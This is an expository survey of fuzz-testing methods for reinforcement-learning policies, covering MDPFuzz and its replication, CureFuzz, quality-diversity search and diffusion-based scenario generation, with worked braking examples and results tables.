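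How much a start-only fuzzer can find depends on what a start contains. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues shift the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles. For a two-legged walking robot, they mutate the sequence of stairs, stumps and flat ground ahead, so the "start" includes obstacles that the robot meets much later. Kang and colleagues mutate 63 of the 66 numbers that define a CARLA run. In MountainCar, a simple task where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, they change only the car's initial position and leave its speed fixed to avoid invalid starts.

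Every restriction of this kind can hide faults. If a fuzzer for the braking example used only starting speeds of 3 or less, the earlier rule of thumb would pass every solvable test, and the fuzzer would miss its failures at speed 5. In the CARLA tests of Pang and colleagues, the policy's car always begins at rest, so the fuzzer tests high-speed driving only if the policy reaches high speed during the run. A fuzzer that varies only the start can't test events that begin mid-run, such as a burst tyre or a failing sensor, unless the start can schedule them. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that mutating only the start may miss bugs, and they leave realistic changes along the whole path to future work.

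### Checking that a start is valid

Miller could feed programs random characters without checking whether they were valid. A program can reject invalid input with an error message, so a crash is always a fault. Fuzzing a policy requires valid starting states, because the policy has no way to reject an invalid one. If the fuzzer places two cars inside each other, the resulting collision doesn't reveal a fault in the policy.

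Pang and colleagues therefore require every mutated start to be valid and solvable. They rely partly on the simulators, since CARLA rejects abnormal starts, and partly on their own limits. They cap aircraft speeds at 1,100 feet per second and put flat ground between the walking robot's obstacles so that it has room to recover. They argue that every start in CARLA is solvable because the policy's car begins at rest and the other vehicles will not cause a crash, so the car can always avoid a crash by staying put.

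The CARLA argument holds only under its own definition of a crash, by which a car that never moves would pass every test. Kang and colleagues also count it as a crash if the car doesn't reach its destination in time, so a car that never moves would always fail. Whether a start is solvable depends on the definition of a crash as well as on the scene, so a tester who changes the definition has to check the starts again.

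### How fuzzing differs from adversarial attacks

Adversarial attacks change what the policy sees while leaving the world as it is. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games by altering the image at every step. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they added to each image x the change

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is small when the policy strongly favours the action it would normally choose. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to move each pixel so as to weaken that preference fastest, and ε limits the size of the move. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the policy's score by half or more. That change is so small that it vanishes when the image is stored with the usual 256 levels of brightness, so an ordinary camera could not even record it.

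*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally models the attack. When the true state is s, the policy sees a nearby state ν(s) and chooses its action based on that, but the action takes effect in s. The paper's example is a car that drives into a wall because its GPS position is slightly off. A fuzzer instead changes the real starting state and lets the policy observe it correctly.

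The two methods therefore find different faults. The policy that brakes only when necessary never crashes from a solvable start, so a fuzzer finds no failures. But if its sensor reads 2 instead of 1 at the last step, when the car is moving at speed 1, the policy keeps that speed and the car hits the wall. A policy can also fail because it decides poorly, even with accurate sensors, as the rule of thumb does at speed 5.

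Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that bears on the question of inconsistent actions. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in any perturbed version of it. (Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.) The worst attack can then lower the expected discounted reward by at most

2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D,

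where R_max is the largest reward, in absolute size, for a single step. Nearly consistent actions thus guarantee a small loss. The converse doesn't follow, and the guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is about 19,800 R_max, while no loss can exceed 200 R_max in any case, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a deterministic policy, D jumps to 1 as soon as a perturbation changes a single action.

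Attacks usually need more access to the policy than fuzzing does. When Huang and colleagues computed their changes on a different policy trained for the same game, the attacks did less damage. A fuzzer only needs to run the policy and observe the states and rewards, which is one reason Kang and colleagues consider fuzzing easier to apply to new policies and tasks.

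## MDPFuzz and its replication

Pang and colleagues developed MDPFuzz, which several later policy fuzzers build on. Its most distinctive part is a measure of how new each run is, used instead of code coverage. In 2024, Mazouni and Gotlieb tested this measure and found that MDPFuzz usually does at least as well without it, though their results were more favorable to the rest of the method.

### The algorithm

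MDPFuzz observes only the states of each run and the cumulative reward, and works as follows:

1. Sample N valid starts at random to form the corpus.
2. Run the policy from each start for up to M steps. Record the cumulative reward r, the energy E and the density p, which is low if the run's sequence of states is unlike those of earlier runs.
3. Pick a seed from the corpus. Seed k has probability E_k / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_n), where n is the current size of the corpus.
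4. Mutate the seed by a small random change that keeps it valid.
5. Run the policy from the mutant, and record its reward r′ and density p′.
6. If the run crashes, save the mutant as a finding.
7. If it does not crash, add the mutant to the corpus if r′ is lower than the parent's r, or if p′ is below a threshold τ.
8. Go back to step 3 until 12 hours have passed.

The fuzzer keeps low-reward mutants because reward functions usually penalise collisions and other violations, so a falling reward suggests that a crash is near. It keeps low-density mutants because they may lead to states that no earlier test has reached, much as AFL keeps inputs that reach new code. It never adds crashing mutants to the corpus, so it does not spend time varying an initial state that already fails.

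The energy of a seed is its sensitivity, an estimate of how much a small change to the start affects the result. The fuzzer adds a random perturbation Δs to the start s, runs the policy again, and computes

E(s) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖.

Here r is the reward from s, r_Δ is the reward from s + Δs, and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Every seed in the corpus therefore needs an extra run to measure r_Δ.

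Suppose the corpus for the braking example holds three starts, and the policy under test is again the rule of thumb to brake when d is at most 2v. The reward is the number of units left in front of the car when it stops, or −10 if it crashes.

| Seed (d, v) | Reward | Perturbed start | Its reward | Energy | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 3) | 2 | (21, 3) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 4) | 2 | (19, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
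| (19, 4) | 1 | (18, 4) | −10 | 11 | 11/12 |

The fuzzer will mostly pick (19, 4), which is sensible because starting one unit closer to the wall leads to a crash. If it instead picks (20, 4) and mutates it to (23, 4), the car stops one unit from the wall. The parent stops two units away, so the fuzzer adds the closer mutant to the corpus.

The seed (20, 3) shows the weakness of relying on a single perturbation. From the perturbed state (21, 3), the car starts braking with 6 units left instead of 5, but at d = 3 and speed 1 the policy keeps the car's speed constant for one more step, so the car again stops two units from the wall. The seed's energy is therefore 0 and the fuzzer will never pick it, even though the policy crashes from (20, 5). A perturbation to (19, 3) would have given the seed an energy of 1.

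### Measuring how new a run is

MDPFuzz measures how new a run is by estimating how densely earlier runs cover the region that the new run passes through. In CARLA, with 100 states per run and 17 numbers per state, this took 0.25 seconds, however many runs had come before. Pang and colleagues also tried comparing each new sequence of states directly with all the earlier ones, which took 54 seconds for 1,000 earlier sequences and 157 seconds for 3,000.

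The Markov property is what makes the estimate feasible. In general, the density of a sequence is the density of its first state, times the density of each later state given everything before it. If the policy is fixed and looks only at the current state, the next state depends only on the current one, so

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_{M−1}) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀) · p(s₂ | s₁) ⋯ p(s_{M−1} | s_{M−2}).

Each conditional density is the density of a pair divided by the density of the pair's first state. The density of the run is therefore

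p = p(s₀) · ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), with t running from 0 to M−2.

MDPFuzz needs only two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. In CARLA, a single state has 17 numbers and a pair has 34, whereas a whole run has 1,700.

Take a run of three states. Suppose the first two states have densities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two successive pairs have densities of 0.2 and 0.1. Then

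p = 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.5) × (0.1 / 0.4) = 0.05.

With the paper's threshold of τ = 0.01, this run does not count as new. If the first pair had a density of only 0.02, p would be 0.005 and the run would count as new, even though each of its states is as familiar as before. The measure can detect an unusual step between two ordinary states.

Both estimates are Gaussian mixture models. Such a model describes a complicated distribution as a weighted sum of K bell curves:

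p(x) = φ₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where φ is a bell's weight, μ its centre and Σ its spread in each direction. Pang and colleagues used K = 10.

Refitting the mixtures from scratch after every new run would be slow, so MDPFuzz adjusts them as it goes. For each bell it stores three running averages, A, B and C. When a run's density falls below τ, the fuzzer goes through the run's states and updates the averages for each state x:

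A ← (1 − γ)A + γw

B ← (1 − γ)B + γwx

C ← (1 − γ)C + γwxxᵀ

Here w is the share of x that the fuzzer assigns to this bell, and γ = 0.01 sets the speed of learning. The new centre is B/A, and the new spread is C/A − (B/A)(B/A)ᵀ. The mixture for pairs works the same way, except that x is two successive states joined into one vector.

For example, a one-dimensional Gaussian with its centre at 0 and a variance of 1 has A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. A state at x = 5 with w = 1 moves the centre to 0.05 and raises the variance to about 1.24. The density at 5 rises twelvefold, from about 1.5 to 18 in a million, so the next run that goes there will look less new. In Pang and colleagues' example, the density of a sequence rises from 0.008 to 0.048 after the update, and similar sequences then no longer count as new.

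This works only if the shares of x add up to 1 across the bells. The published pseudocode omits this normalization and sets w to the bell's weighted density at x. In the example, w would then be 1.5 in a million instead of 1, and the mixture would learn almost nothing from unfamiliar states, where learning matters most. The omission may be just shorthand, but anyone who implements the pseudocode literally will get a measure that barely adapts.

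### Why the threshold hardly matters

Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at about 4. The factors p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t) can therefore be above or below 1, and a product of 100 of them can be very large or very small. The product is about 80 million if every factor is 1.2, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if every factor is 0.8.

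The result also depends on the units, so a fixed threshold of 0.01 has no natural meaning. Stretching every coordinate of the CARLA states by 1% would divide the density of a 100-state run by 1.01^1,700, or about 22 million, without changing the driving.

This probably explains why Mazouni and Gotlieb saw little difference between thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They observed that most densities were close to zero or infinity, so few runs fell between the thresholds. Over 100 steps, a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to an average factor of about 0.955 per step, and a threshold of 1 to an average factor of 1. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 therefore changes the result only for runs whose average factor is between 0.955 and 1. Averaging the logarithms of the factors would at least have given a number that doesn't grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the run.

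### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five policies. Two drive in CARLA. One of these, the competition winner from the forced-steering experiment, was trained with reinforcement learning. The other learned by imitating an expert and led the CARLA leaderboard at the time. The third policy is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The fourth controls three agents in Cooperative Navigation, a simple game in which they must reach landmarks without bumping into one another. The fifth makes a two-legged robot walk over rough ground in BipedalWalker.

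For each policy, they sampled random starts for about two hours and then fuzzed for 12 hours. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) later ran the original code five times per policy on their own hardware. The last column gives their averages.

| Policy | Steps per run | Mutants tested | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 mutants | Crashes in the later rerun |
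|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 46 | 120 |
| CARLA, imitation | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 28 | 86 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,628 | 136 | 0.8 | 183 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 100 | 530,805 | 80 | 0.15 | 52 |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,695 | 129 | 19 | 126 |

The fuzzer clearly finds crashes, and another team can get similar numbers from the same code. But Pang and colleagues did not count the crashes that random starts would have produced, so these figures don't show that the guidance helped. There is some reason to doubt that it helped on BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues tested what seems to be the same walking policy and found that it fails from about 1.6% of random starts. At that rate, 6,695 random starts would have produced about 107 crashes, not far below the 129 that MDPFuzz found.

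Pang and colleagues tested whether the density helped by running MDPFuzz without it, so that the fuzzer kept a mutant only if its reward was lower than its parent's. They report that this version found far fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the two versions were close for the first four hours. The reduced version then found hardly anything more and soon stopped, while the full version found another 37 crashes. Pang and colleagues say the reduced version stopped because it had run out of seeds, which is odd because the published algorithm never removes a seed from the corpus.

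They also claimed that the density led MDPFuzz to a wider range of state sequences. Their evidence is a pair of plots for the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which the mixtures from the full version cover a larger area than those from the reduced version. But the full version keeps mutants because they lie outside its mixtures, then widens the mixtures to include them. The area would likely grow whether or not the runs revealed more kinds of failure.

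### Faults in the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb wanted to check these claims and began by reviewing the code, corresponding with its authors as they went. They found three outright bugs:

- In Cooperative Navigation, the corpus stored a reference to the simulator's live state instead of a copy of the start. The stored "start" changed as the run went on, so the fuzzer ended up mutating final states, from which runs tend to be very short.
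- In the same task, the code generated a perturbed start to measure each initial seed's sensitivity but never used it. With the first bug fixed, the code would run the same start twice and every initial seed would have an energy of 0.
- In BipedalWalker, someone had disabled the check that a mutant differs from its parent. About 20% of the mutants were exact copies.

The code also departed from the published algorithm in ways that seem deliberate. It capped each factor in the density at 1, perhaps so that densities could be treated as probabilities. As a result, a familiar step can no longer offset an unfamiliar one. For example, if p(s₀) is 1 and a run has 50 factors of 1.2 and 50 of 0.8, the published formula gives a density of 0.13, which is above the threshold. The code gives about 1 in 70,000, so the run counts as new.

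The code also departed from the paper by updating the single-state mixture with only the first state of a run, and the pair mixture with only 10% of the states. The authors defended this as a good compromise between speed and accuracy. The values of K, τ and γ in the code also differed from those in the paper, and varied between tasks. The authors said they had used the published values in their experiments and changed the code later for debugging.

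The most serious gap in the evidence for the claim about density was the lack of a proper comparison with a version without density guidance. The code included such a version only for BipedalWalker, and it still computed every density and then ignored it, so it spent the time without getting any benefit. That time is considerable. In the rerun by He, Yang and colleagues, MDPFuzz spent almost a second per mutant on its own calculations in BipedalWalker and in one of the CARLA tests. If the original experiments used this kind of comparison, they put the version without density guidance at an unfair disadvantage.

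### Running the corrected code

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, restored the published settings, and wrote a simpler fuzzer that keeps the sensitivity and the reward rule but never computes a density. They then repeated the original experiment on one policy for each of the four tasks, with three runs per version. They gave each run 12 hours of fuzzing, or 24 in CARLA.

The simpler fuzzer found more crashes than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and the corrected Cooperative Navigation. MDPFuzz found more only in CARLA. Speed is part of the reason. In the first three tasks, the simpler fuzzer needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. In CARLA, where the simulator takes up most of the time, it needed 16 hours to run as many as MDPFuzz ran in 24. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler fuzzer was ahead from the beginning in the first three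 tasks.

When Mazouni and Gotlieb left the bugs in Cooperative Navigation unfixed, MDPFuzz also won on that task, as it had in the original paper. They conclude that the bugs were already present during the original experiments. If so, most of the 80 crashes reported for that task came from a fuzzer that was mutating the wrong states, and the result is weak evidence about the published method. The same may apply to the 52 crashes in the later rerun, which used the original code.

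Mazouni and Gotlieb admit that the simpler fuzzer's higher speed doesn't explain why MDPFuzz beat it only in CARLA. They suspect their results differ from the original ones because the original team ran its comparison by switching off the density rule but leaving the density calculations in place, which is what that team advised them to do by email.

### Rebuilding the fuzzer

Fixing the existing code would not show whether the published algorithm does better than its implementation, so Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote MDPFuzz from scratch, following the pseudocode and leaving out the cap and the partial updates. They also added random testing as a baseline and three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and driving a taxi around a grid to pick up passengers (Taxi).

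Every method now had a budget of 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours, and the fuzzers spent 1,000 of these on the initial corpus. This removed the simpler fuzzer's speed advantage, so any remaining difference had to come from the starts each fuzzer chose. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran each method five times per task, or three times in CARLA, and compared the medians.

| Task | Corrected code, equal time | Rebuilt fuzzers, equal number of tests |
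|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Simpler fuzzer found more | Simpler fuzzer found 175% more |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz found more | Simpler fuzzer found 33% more |
| BipedalWalker | Simpler fuzzer found more | No large difference |
| Cooperative Navigation | Simpler fuzzer found more | No large difference |
| Cart Pole, Taxi | Not included | No large difference |
| Lunar Lander | Not included | No difference, even from random testing |

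Both fuzzers beat random testing in every task except Lunar Lander. The density never increased the number of crashes found, and in ACAS Xu it seems to have reduced it substantially, although the simpler fuzzer's results there varied widely from run to run. One possible reason is that when densities are nearly always close to zero or infinity, the rule admits mutants to the corpus largely regardless of how close they are to a crash. Calculating the density also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA.

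The two experiments disagree only on the CARLA task. The corrected code still contained the cap and the partial updates, which the rebuilt version left out, so these changes may have improved on the published algorithm. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because each result comes from three runs per method in a simulator whose randomness the testers could not fully control.

The rebuilt version isn't an exact copy of the published one either. As printed, Mazouni and Gotlieb's algorithm updates the mixtures after every mutant that joins the corpus, while the original updates them after every low-density run, including runs that crash. This difference seems unlikely to have changed the outcome, since the corrected original code had already lost in three of four tasks.

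Poorly chosen settings don't seem to explain the poor results. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of K and γ, with between 6 and 14 Gaussian components, and no combination was best across the tasks. In most tasks the settings made no significant difference. Smaller values sometimes did slightly better, which gives little reason to think a more detailed mixture would have helped.

Lunar Lander also shows a limit of the simpler fuzzer. A start consists of two numbers, the initial sideways and vertical force on the spacecraft. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the policy from four million evenly spaced starts, and it failed from about 0.5% of them. The failures were clustered, with a dense region in one corner. With 5,000 tests, neither fuzzer did better than random testing, even though making small mutations to near misses should lead a fuzzer towards a cluster. Random testing would find about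 25 failures at that failure rate.

### What is left of the original claims

The claim that MDPFuzz finds crashes in trained policies is well supported, since two other teams have confirmed it. The replication strengthened the case for guided fuzzing because it included the comparison with random testing that the original paper lacked. The simpler fuzzer's guidance consists of picking sensitive seeds more often and keeping mutants with a lower reward than their parents. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Mazouni and Gotlieb tested these two rules separately, so one of them may contribute little.

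The replication did not support the claim that the density helps find more crashes. Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend against using the density, but limit that advice to this particular measure. A better measure of newness might still be useful, especially one that does not multiply a hundred uncertain factors.

It is harder to settle whether the density leads to more varied crashes, because the replication mainly counted crashes and did not sort them into kinds. A fuzzer can raise its count by finding the same failure from many slightly different starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb did plot the failing starts in two dimensions. In CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, the failures from random testing were widely scattered, while those from both fuzzers were concentrated in a few clusters. The plots give no sign that the density made MDPFuzz explore more widely, but a two-dimensional plot of CARLA starts,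 which have 406 dimensions in this setup, can easily mislead.

The replication also did not repeat the original experiment in retraining the ACAS Xu networks on the crashes that MDPFuzz had found.

Since the replication, the name MDPFuzz has referred to two fuzzers, one with the density and one without. Mazouni and Gotlieb released their code as a package, described in PyPI's *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, which lets the user turn the density on or off. Kang and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison ranks MDPFuzz first for the number of crashes found, used an "updated version" that they chose because of the replication. They don't state whether the density was on, but they describe the guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, which suggests that it was off. If so, the top-ranked fuzzer lacks the feature that Pang and colleagues considered a main strength.

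## Fuzzers that search for new behaviour

A fuzzer can report many crashes that all come from one fault. In the braking example, the policy that brakes when d is at most 2v crashes from (18, 4), (22, 4) and (26, 4). In all three runs, the car first brakes at speed 4 with 6 units left, so the last steps are identical. Pang and colleagues gave MDPFuzz its density estimate partly to avoid such repeats, but it did not help in the replication. Other fuzzers use different signals of newness. Computing any such signal takes time away from running tests, and each signal relies on an assumption about when two runs are alike.

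### Novelty as a prediction error

CureFuzz, by He, Yang and colleagues, borrows a method that reinforcement learning uses to make policies explore. It sets up two small neural networks of the same shape. The target network T has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The predictor network P learns to reproduce those outputs. The novelty of a state s is the prediction error

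E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

CureFuzz averages this error over all the states in a run, and trains the predictor on the same states as it goes.

The target's outputs carry no information about driving or walking. They are useful only because the predictor must be trained to match them. Training lowers the error on the states the fuzzer visits, and usually on similar states too, because a small change in the input tends to change both networks' outputs only slightly. The predictor has not been trained to match the target in regions the fuzzer has not visited.

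The effect appears in a small example where each network is replaced by a weighted sum of the two numbers (a, b) that describe a state. The target is T = 2a − b. The predictor is P = w₁a + w₂b, with both weights starting at 0. Each visit to a state changes the weights (w₁, w₂) by 0.5 · (T − P) · (a, b). In this example, the fuzzer visits only (1, 0), three times.

| State | Error at first | After 1 visit to (1, 0) | After 2 | After 3 |
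|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), visited | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| (1, 0.1), close to it | 3.61 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1), unlike it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), far from it | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The close neighbour now looks familiar even though the fuzzer never visited it, while (0, 1) looks as new as before. But the signal can also mislead. At first (1, 0) scores four times as high as (0, 1), although both are equally new, because the target gives more weight to a. Later (2, 0) looks more familiar than (0, 1), although the fuzzer has never been near either, because the predictor extrapolates correctly. Real networks extrapolate less accurately than a weighted sum, but CureFuzz still depends on the predictor doing badly wherever it has not been trained.

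The prediction error is one of three terms in a seed's energy:

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γr′.

Here r is the cumulative reward, i is the average prediction error, and α, β and γ are constants. The last term, r′, is the distance between the final states of the run and a second run from a slightly perturbed start. He and colleagues call it robustness, although a high value means that the outcome is sensitive to small changes. Because the terms are added and the exponentials are never zero, every seed has some chance of being selected. A seed whose perturbed run gives the same result, such as (20, 3) in the earlier example for MDPFuzz, could therefore still be selected. But rewards differ greatly in scale between tasks, so constants that suit one task could let a single seed dominate selection in another.

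CureFuzz adds mutants to the corpus by the same rule as MDPFuzz, except that it uses a high prediction error instead of a low density. CureFuzz spent between 0.005 and 0.011 seconds per test on its own calculations, a small fraction of what MDPFuzz needed. The table gives the average number of crashes in 12 hours of fuzzing. The middle column shows the results for CureFuzz after He and colleagues removed only the prediction error.

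| Policy | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without prediction error | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 53 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 46 | 268 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52 | 29 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 367 | 658 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that the prediction error helps, since CureFuzz found between 44% and 84% fewer crashes without it. The comparison with MDPFuzz is weaker, because He et al. ran the original MDPFuzz code before Mazouni and Gotlieb had reported its bugs, and did not include random testing. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found almost three times as many crashes as MDPFuzz even without the prediction error, perhaps mostly because it was faster.

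He and colleagues also divided the state space into a grid and counted the cells that contained a crash. For the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz found crashes in 89 cells and MDPFuzz in 30 when each dimension had 100 intervals. With five intervals, the counts were 10 and 9. A fine grid can count slightly different versions of the same crash as different kinds, so the advantage in variety depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the state space.

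CureFuzz also seems to discard seeds too readily. Kang and colleagues found that it stopped well before its 12-hour limit on two simpler tasks, which they attribute to aggressive pruning of the corpus. The published pseudocode has no step that removes a seed, so the pruning is presumably in the released code. On BipedalWalker they gave CureFuzz 1,000 seeds and it found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of five repetitions, which suggests that it drops a seed after the first crash. That would prevent repeats, but it would also stop CureFuzz from finding a second, different fault from the same seed.

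### Stopping a run before it ends

CureFuzz evaluates a run after it ends. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, tries to save simulator time by stopping repetitive runs early. According to Kang and colleagues, it compares the states so far with a sample of stored "golden" sequences. It does this with a Siamese network, passing both sequences through the same neural network and comparing the outputs. SeqDivFuzz then takes a vote over k comparisons and stops the run if it is too similar to the stored sequences.

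Whether stopping runs early helps depends on which crashes the fuzzer misses as a result. Suppose it stops half of its runs a third of the way through. The average run then takes two thirds of the time, so the fuzzer can start 1.5 times as many. It finds more crashes overall only if the stopped runs would have produced less than a third of them. Stopping runs at random would lose half. A tester who wants only new kinds of crash can accept losing more, provided the lost ones are repeats. The comparisons also take time, and Kang and colleagues found that they considerably reduced the number of mutants SeqDivFuzz could test.

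The underlying assumption is that runs which begin alike end alike, and it fails in the braking example. A car that starts from (20, 4) reaches distances of 16, 12 and 8, then brakes and stops 2 units from the wall. From (18, 4), the distances are 14, 10 and 6, and the car crashes. After three steps, the two runs have the same speed and differ by only 2 units of distance. A similarity check at that point could easily classify the second run as a repeat of the first, and a fuzzer that then discarded the seed could not mutate it either.

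*干扰惰性序列的连续决策模型模糊测试* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer fuzzer, IIFuzzing, that stops runs for a different reason. It uses a model trained to recognise "inert" sequences, which will not end in failure, and cuts them short. IIFuzzing would let the run from (18, 4) continue if its model had learned that 6 units are too few at speed 4. But the model can learn only from failures that the fuzzer has already found. A run that leads to a new kind of failure may look inert until just before the failure happens, and these failures are the most important ones to find in a search for new behaviour.

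### Keeping one test for each kind of behaviour

Another approach lets every run finish and sorts the results by what the policy did. Quality-diversity search comes from robotics, where researchers use it to collect policies that solve the same task in different ways. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the policy fixed and search over starts instead. Their main version uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

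1. Run the policy from 1,000 random starts.
2. Describe each run by two numbers, the behaviour descriptors, which place it in one cell of a 50 × 50 grid.
3. If the cell is empty, store the start there. If it is occupied, keep whichever start gave the lower cumulative reward.
4. Mutate the stored starts, run the policy from the mutants and place them in the grid in the same way, until the total reaches 5,000 tests.

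In the braking example, the descriptors could be the car's speed and distance when it first brakes. The crashes from (18, 4), (22, 4) and (26, 4) would then share a cell, and the grid would keep only one of them. If a tester instead used the starting speed and the length of the run, the crashes would occupy three cells and look like three kinds of failure.

The grid can lose failures it has found, because a run with lower reward replaces one with higher reward in the same cell. A run that succeeds slowly can therefore displace one that fails with a higher reward. After the search, the tester has to pick out the failures among the stored starts.

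Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour. They repeated each experiment ten times and reported the number of failures relative to random testing.

| Task | Behaviour descriptors | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | Average distance from the goal, average body angle | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
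| Lunar Lander | Position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Taxi | Steps to pick up the passenger, steps to drop them off | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The result for Lunar Lander is striking because neither fuzzer in the replication of MDPFuzz had beaten random testing on that task. The failures on Lunar Lander were also clearly more varied. The number of cells with at least one failure rose by 189% with MAP-Elites and 138% with Novelty Search. On the other two tasks, no method differed much from random testing by this measure.

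Even on Lunar Lander, failures were less varied by a second measure: the states in which failed runs ended were up to 30% closer together than in random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touches down in many different places and later hits the same edge of the landscape. The descriptors record only the first contact, so they count these runs as different behaviours. If the policy always mishandles that edge, a developer might reasonably call it one fault.

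The assumption most likely to fail is that the descriptors are well chosen, because someone has to design them for each task. Across four pairs of descriptors for BipedalWalker, the advantage of MAP-Elites over random testing ranged from 11.5% to 30%. Novelty Search varied far more, from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. All four pairs came from earlier research on the same walking robot, so a tester with an unfamiliar task might do worse. MAP-Elites adds little computation, since it only has to look up a cell and compare two rewards.

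The 2024 experiments fixed all randomness, so each start led to one behaviour and one cell. In a random environment, the same start could land in several cells. In the journal version, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues make use of this variation by running the simulator several times from each start for every test. They use the results to build general-purpose descriptors that require no knowledge of the task. They report more varied failures "without significantly reducing fault discovery", a more modest claim than the rise in failures they reported in 2024.

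Betten and colleagues use a similar grid to assemble a test suite for policies that do not exist yet. They run each start with several strong policies and discard it if none of them passes, which keeps impossible tests out of the suite. From the remaining starts in each cell, they keep the one that the most policies fail. The method requires one run per policy for every candidate, and a start that is hard for the existing policies may be easy for a new one that learned differently.

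### Generating starts with a learned model

Mutation produces starts close to ones the fuzzer already has, and someone must write rules to keep them valid. *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces mutation with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise that the programmer has added to its training examples. It can then turn pure noise into new examples that resemble the training examples. If those are normal starts, the model should produce mostly valid starts without hand-written rules, even for a complicated scene.

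Normal starts rarely lead to crashes, so the fuzzer then tunes the model to favour starts from which the policy ends in an unfamiliar state. But the further the tuning moves the model away from normal starts, the less its original training guarantees that the results are valid.

On five benchmarks, Li et al.'s diffusion method found more varied failures than earlier methods did. He et al., who later tested it against CureFuzz, object that it ignores everything before the final state. Two cars that end up against the same wall would look alike even if one braked too late and the other steered wrongly. In Cooperative Navigation, the diffusion method found 185 crashes and CureFuzz found 85, but most of the diffusion method's crashes involved agents near the edges of the field. Its search apparently kept returning to one productive region.

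The method's other weakness is that it retrains its model in every iteration, which is why He and colleagues left it out of their comparison of running times. The extra computation may matter little in a slow simulator, but in a fast one, a fuzzer could run many random starts in the time it takes to retrain the model.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate whole collisions instead of starting states. In the test scene, a self-driving car must cross an intersection while another vehicle interferes. Given any initial state of the intersection, the model generates trajectories in which the two vehicles collide, and it trains without an external dataset of accidents. It is meant to learn the full distribution of failures, which would show a tester how the car tends to fail from a given state as well as whether it can.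 A distribution learned from simulated failures can still miss kinds of failure that never came up in training.

Other recent methods change how the generator selects new scenarios. *DiCriTest* (2025) alternates between making small changes to scenarios that have come close to failure and jumping to unexplored parts of the space. The timing of each switch depends on both the scenario's parameters and the policy's behaviour. This timing matters because a fuzzer that settles too early on a few promising regions has the same problem as one that prunes good seeds. In tests on five policies, the method produced 56% more critical scenarios on average than earlier methods. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) uses a large language model to propose scenarios, giving it each test result before it proposes the next one. This avoids training a generator for each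 task, but every proposal requires a call to a large model.

### Splicing recorded runs together

All the methods so far must run the simulator to learn what happens from a given starting state. STARLA, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, avoids many of these runs by building new trajectories out of old ones. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters them, and gives the fittest the best chance of surviving to the next round. Each candidate is a complete trajectory, stored as a sequence of states and actions.

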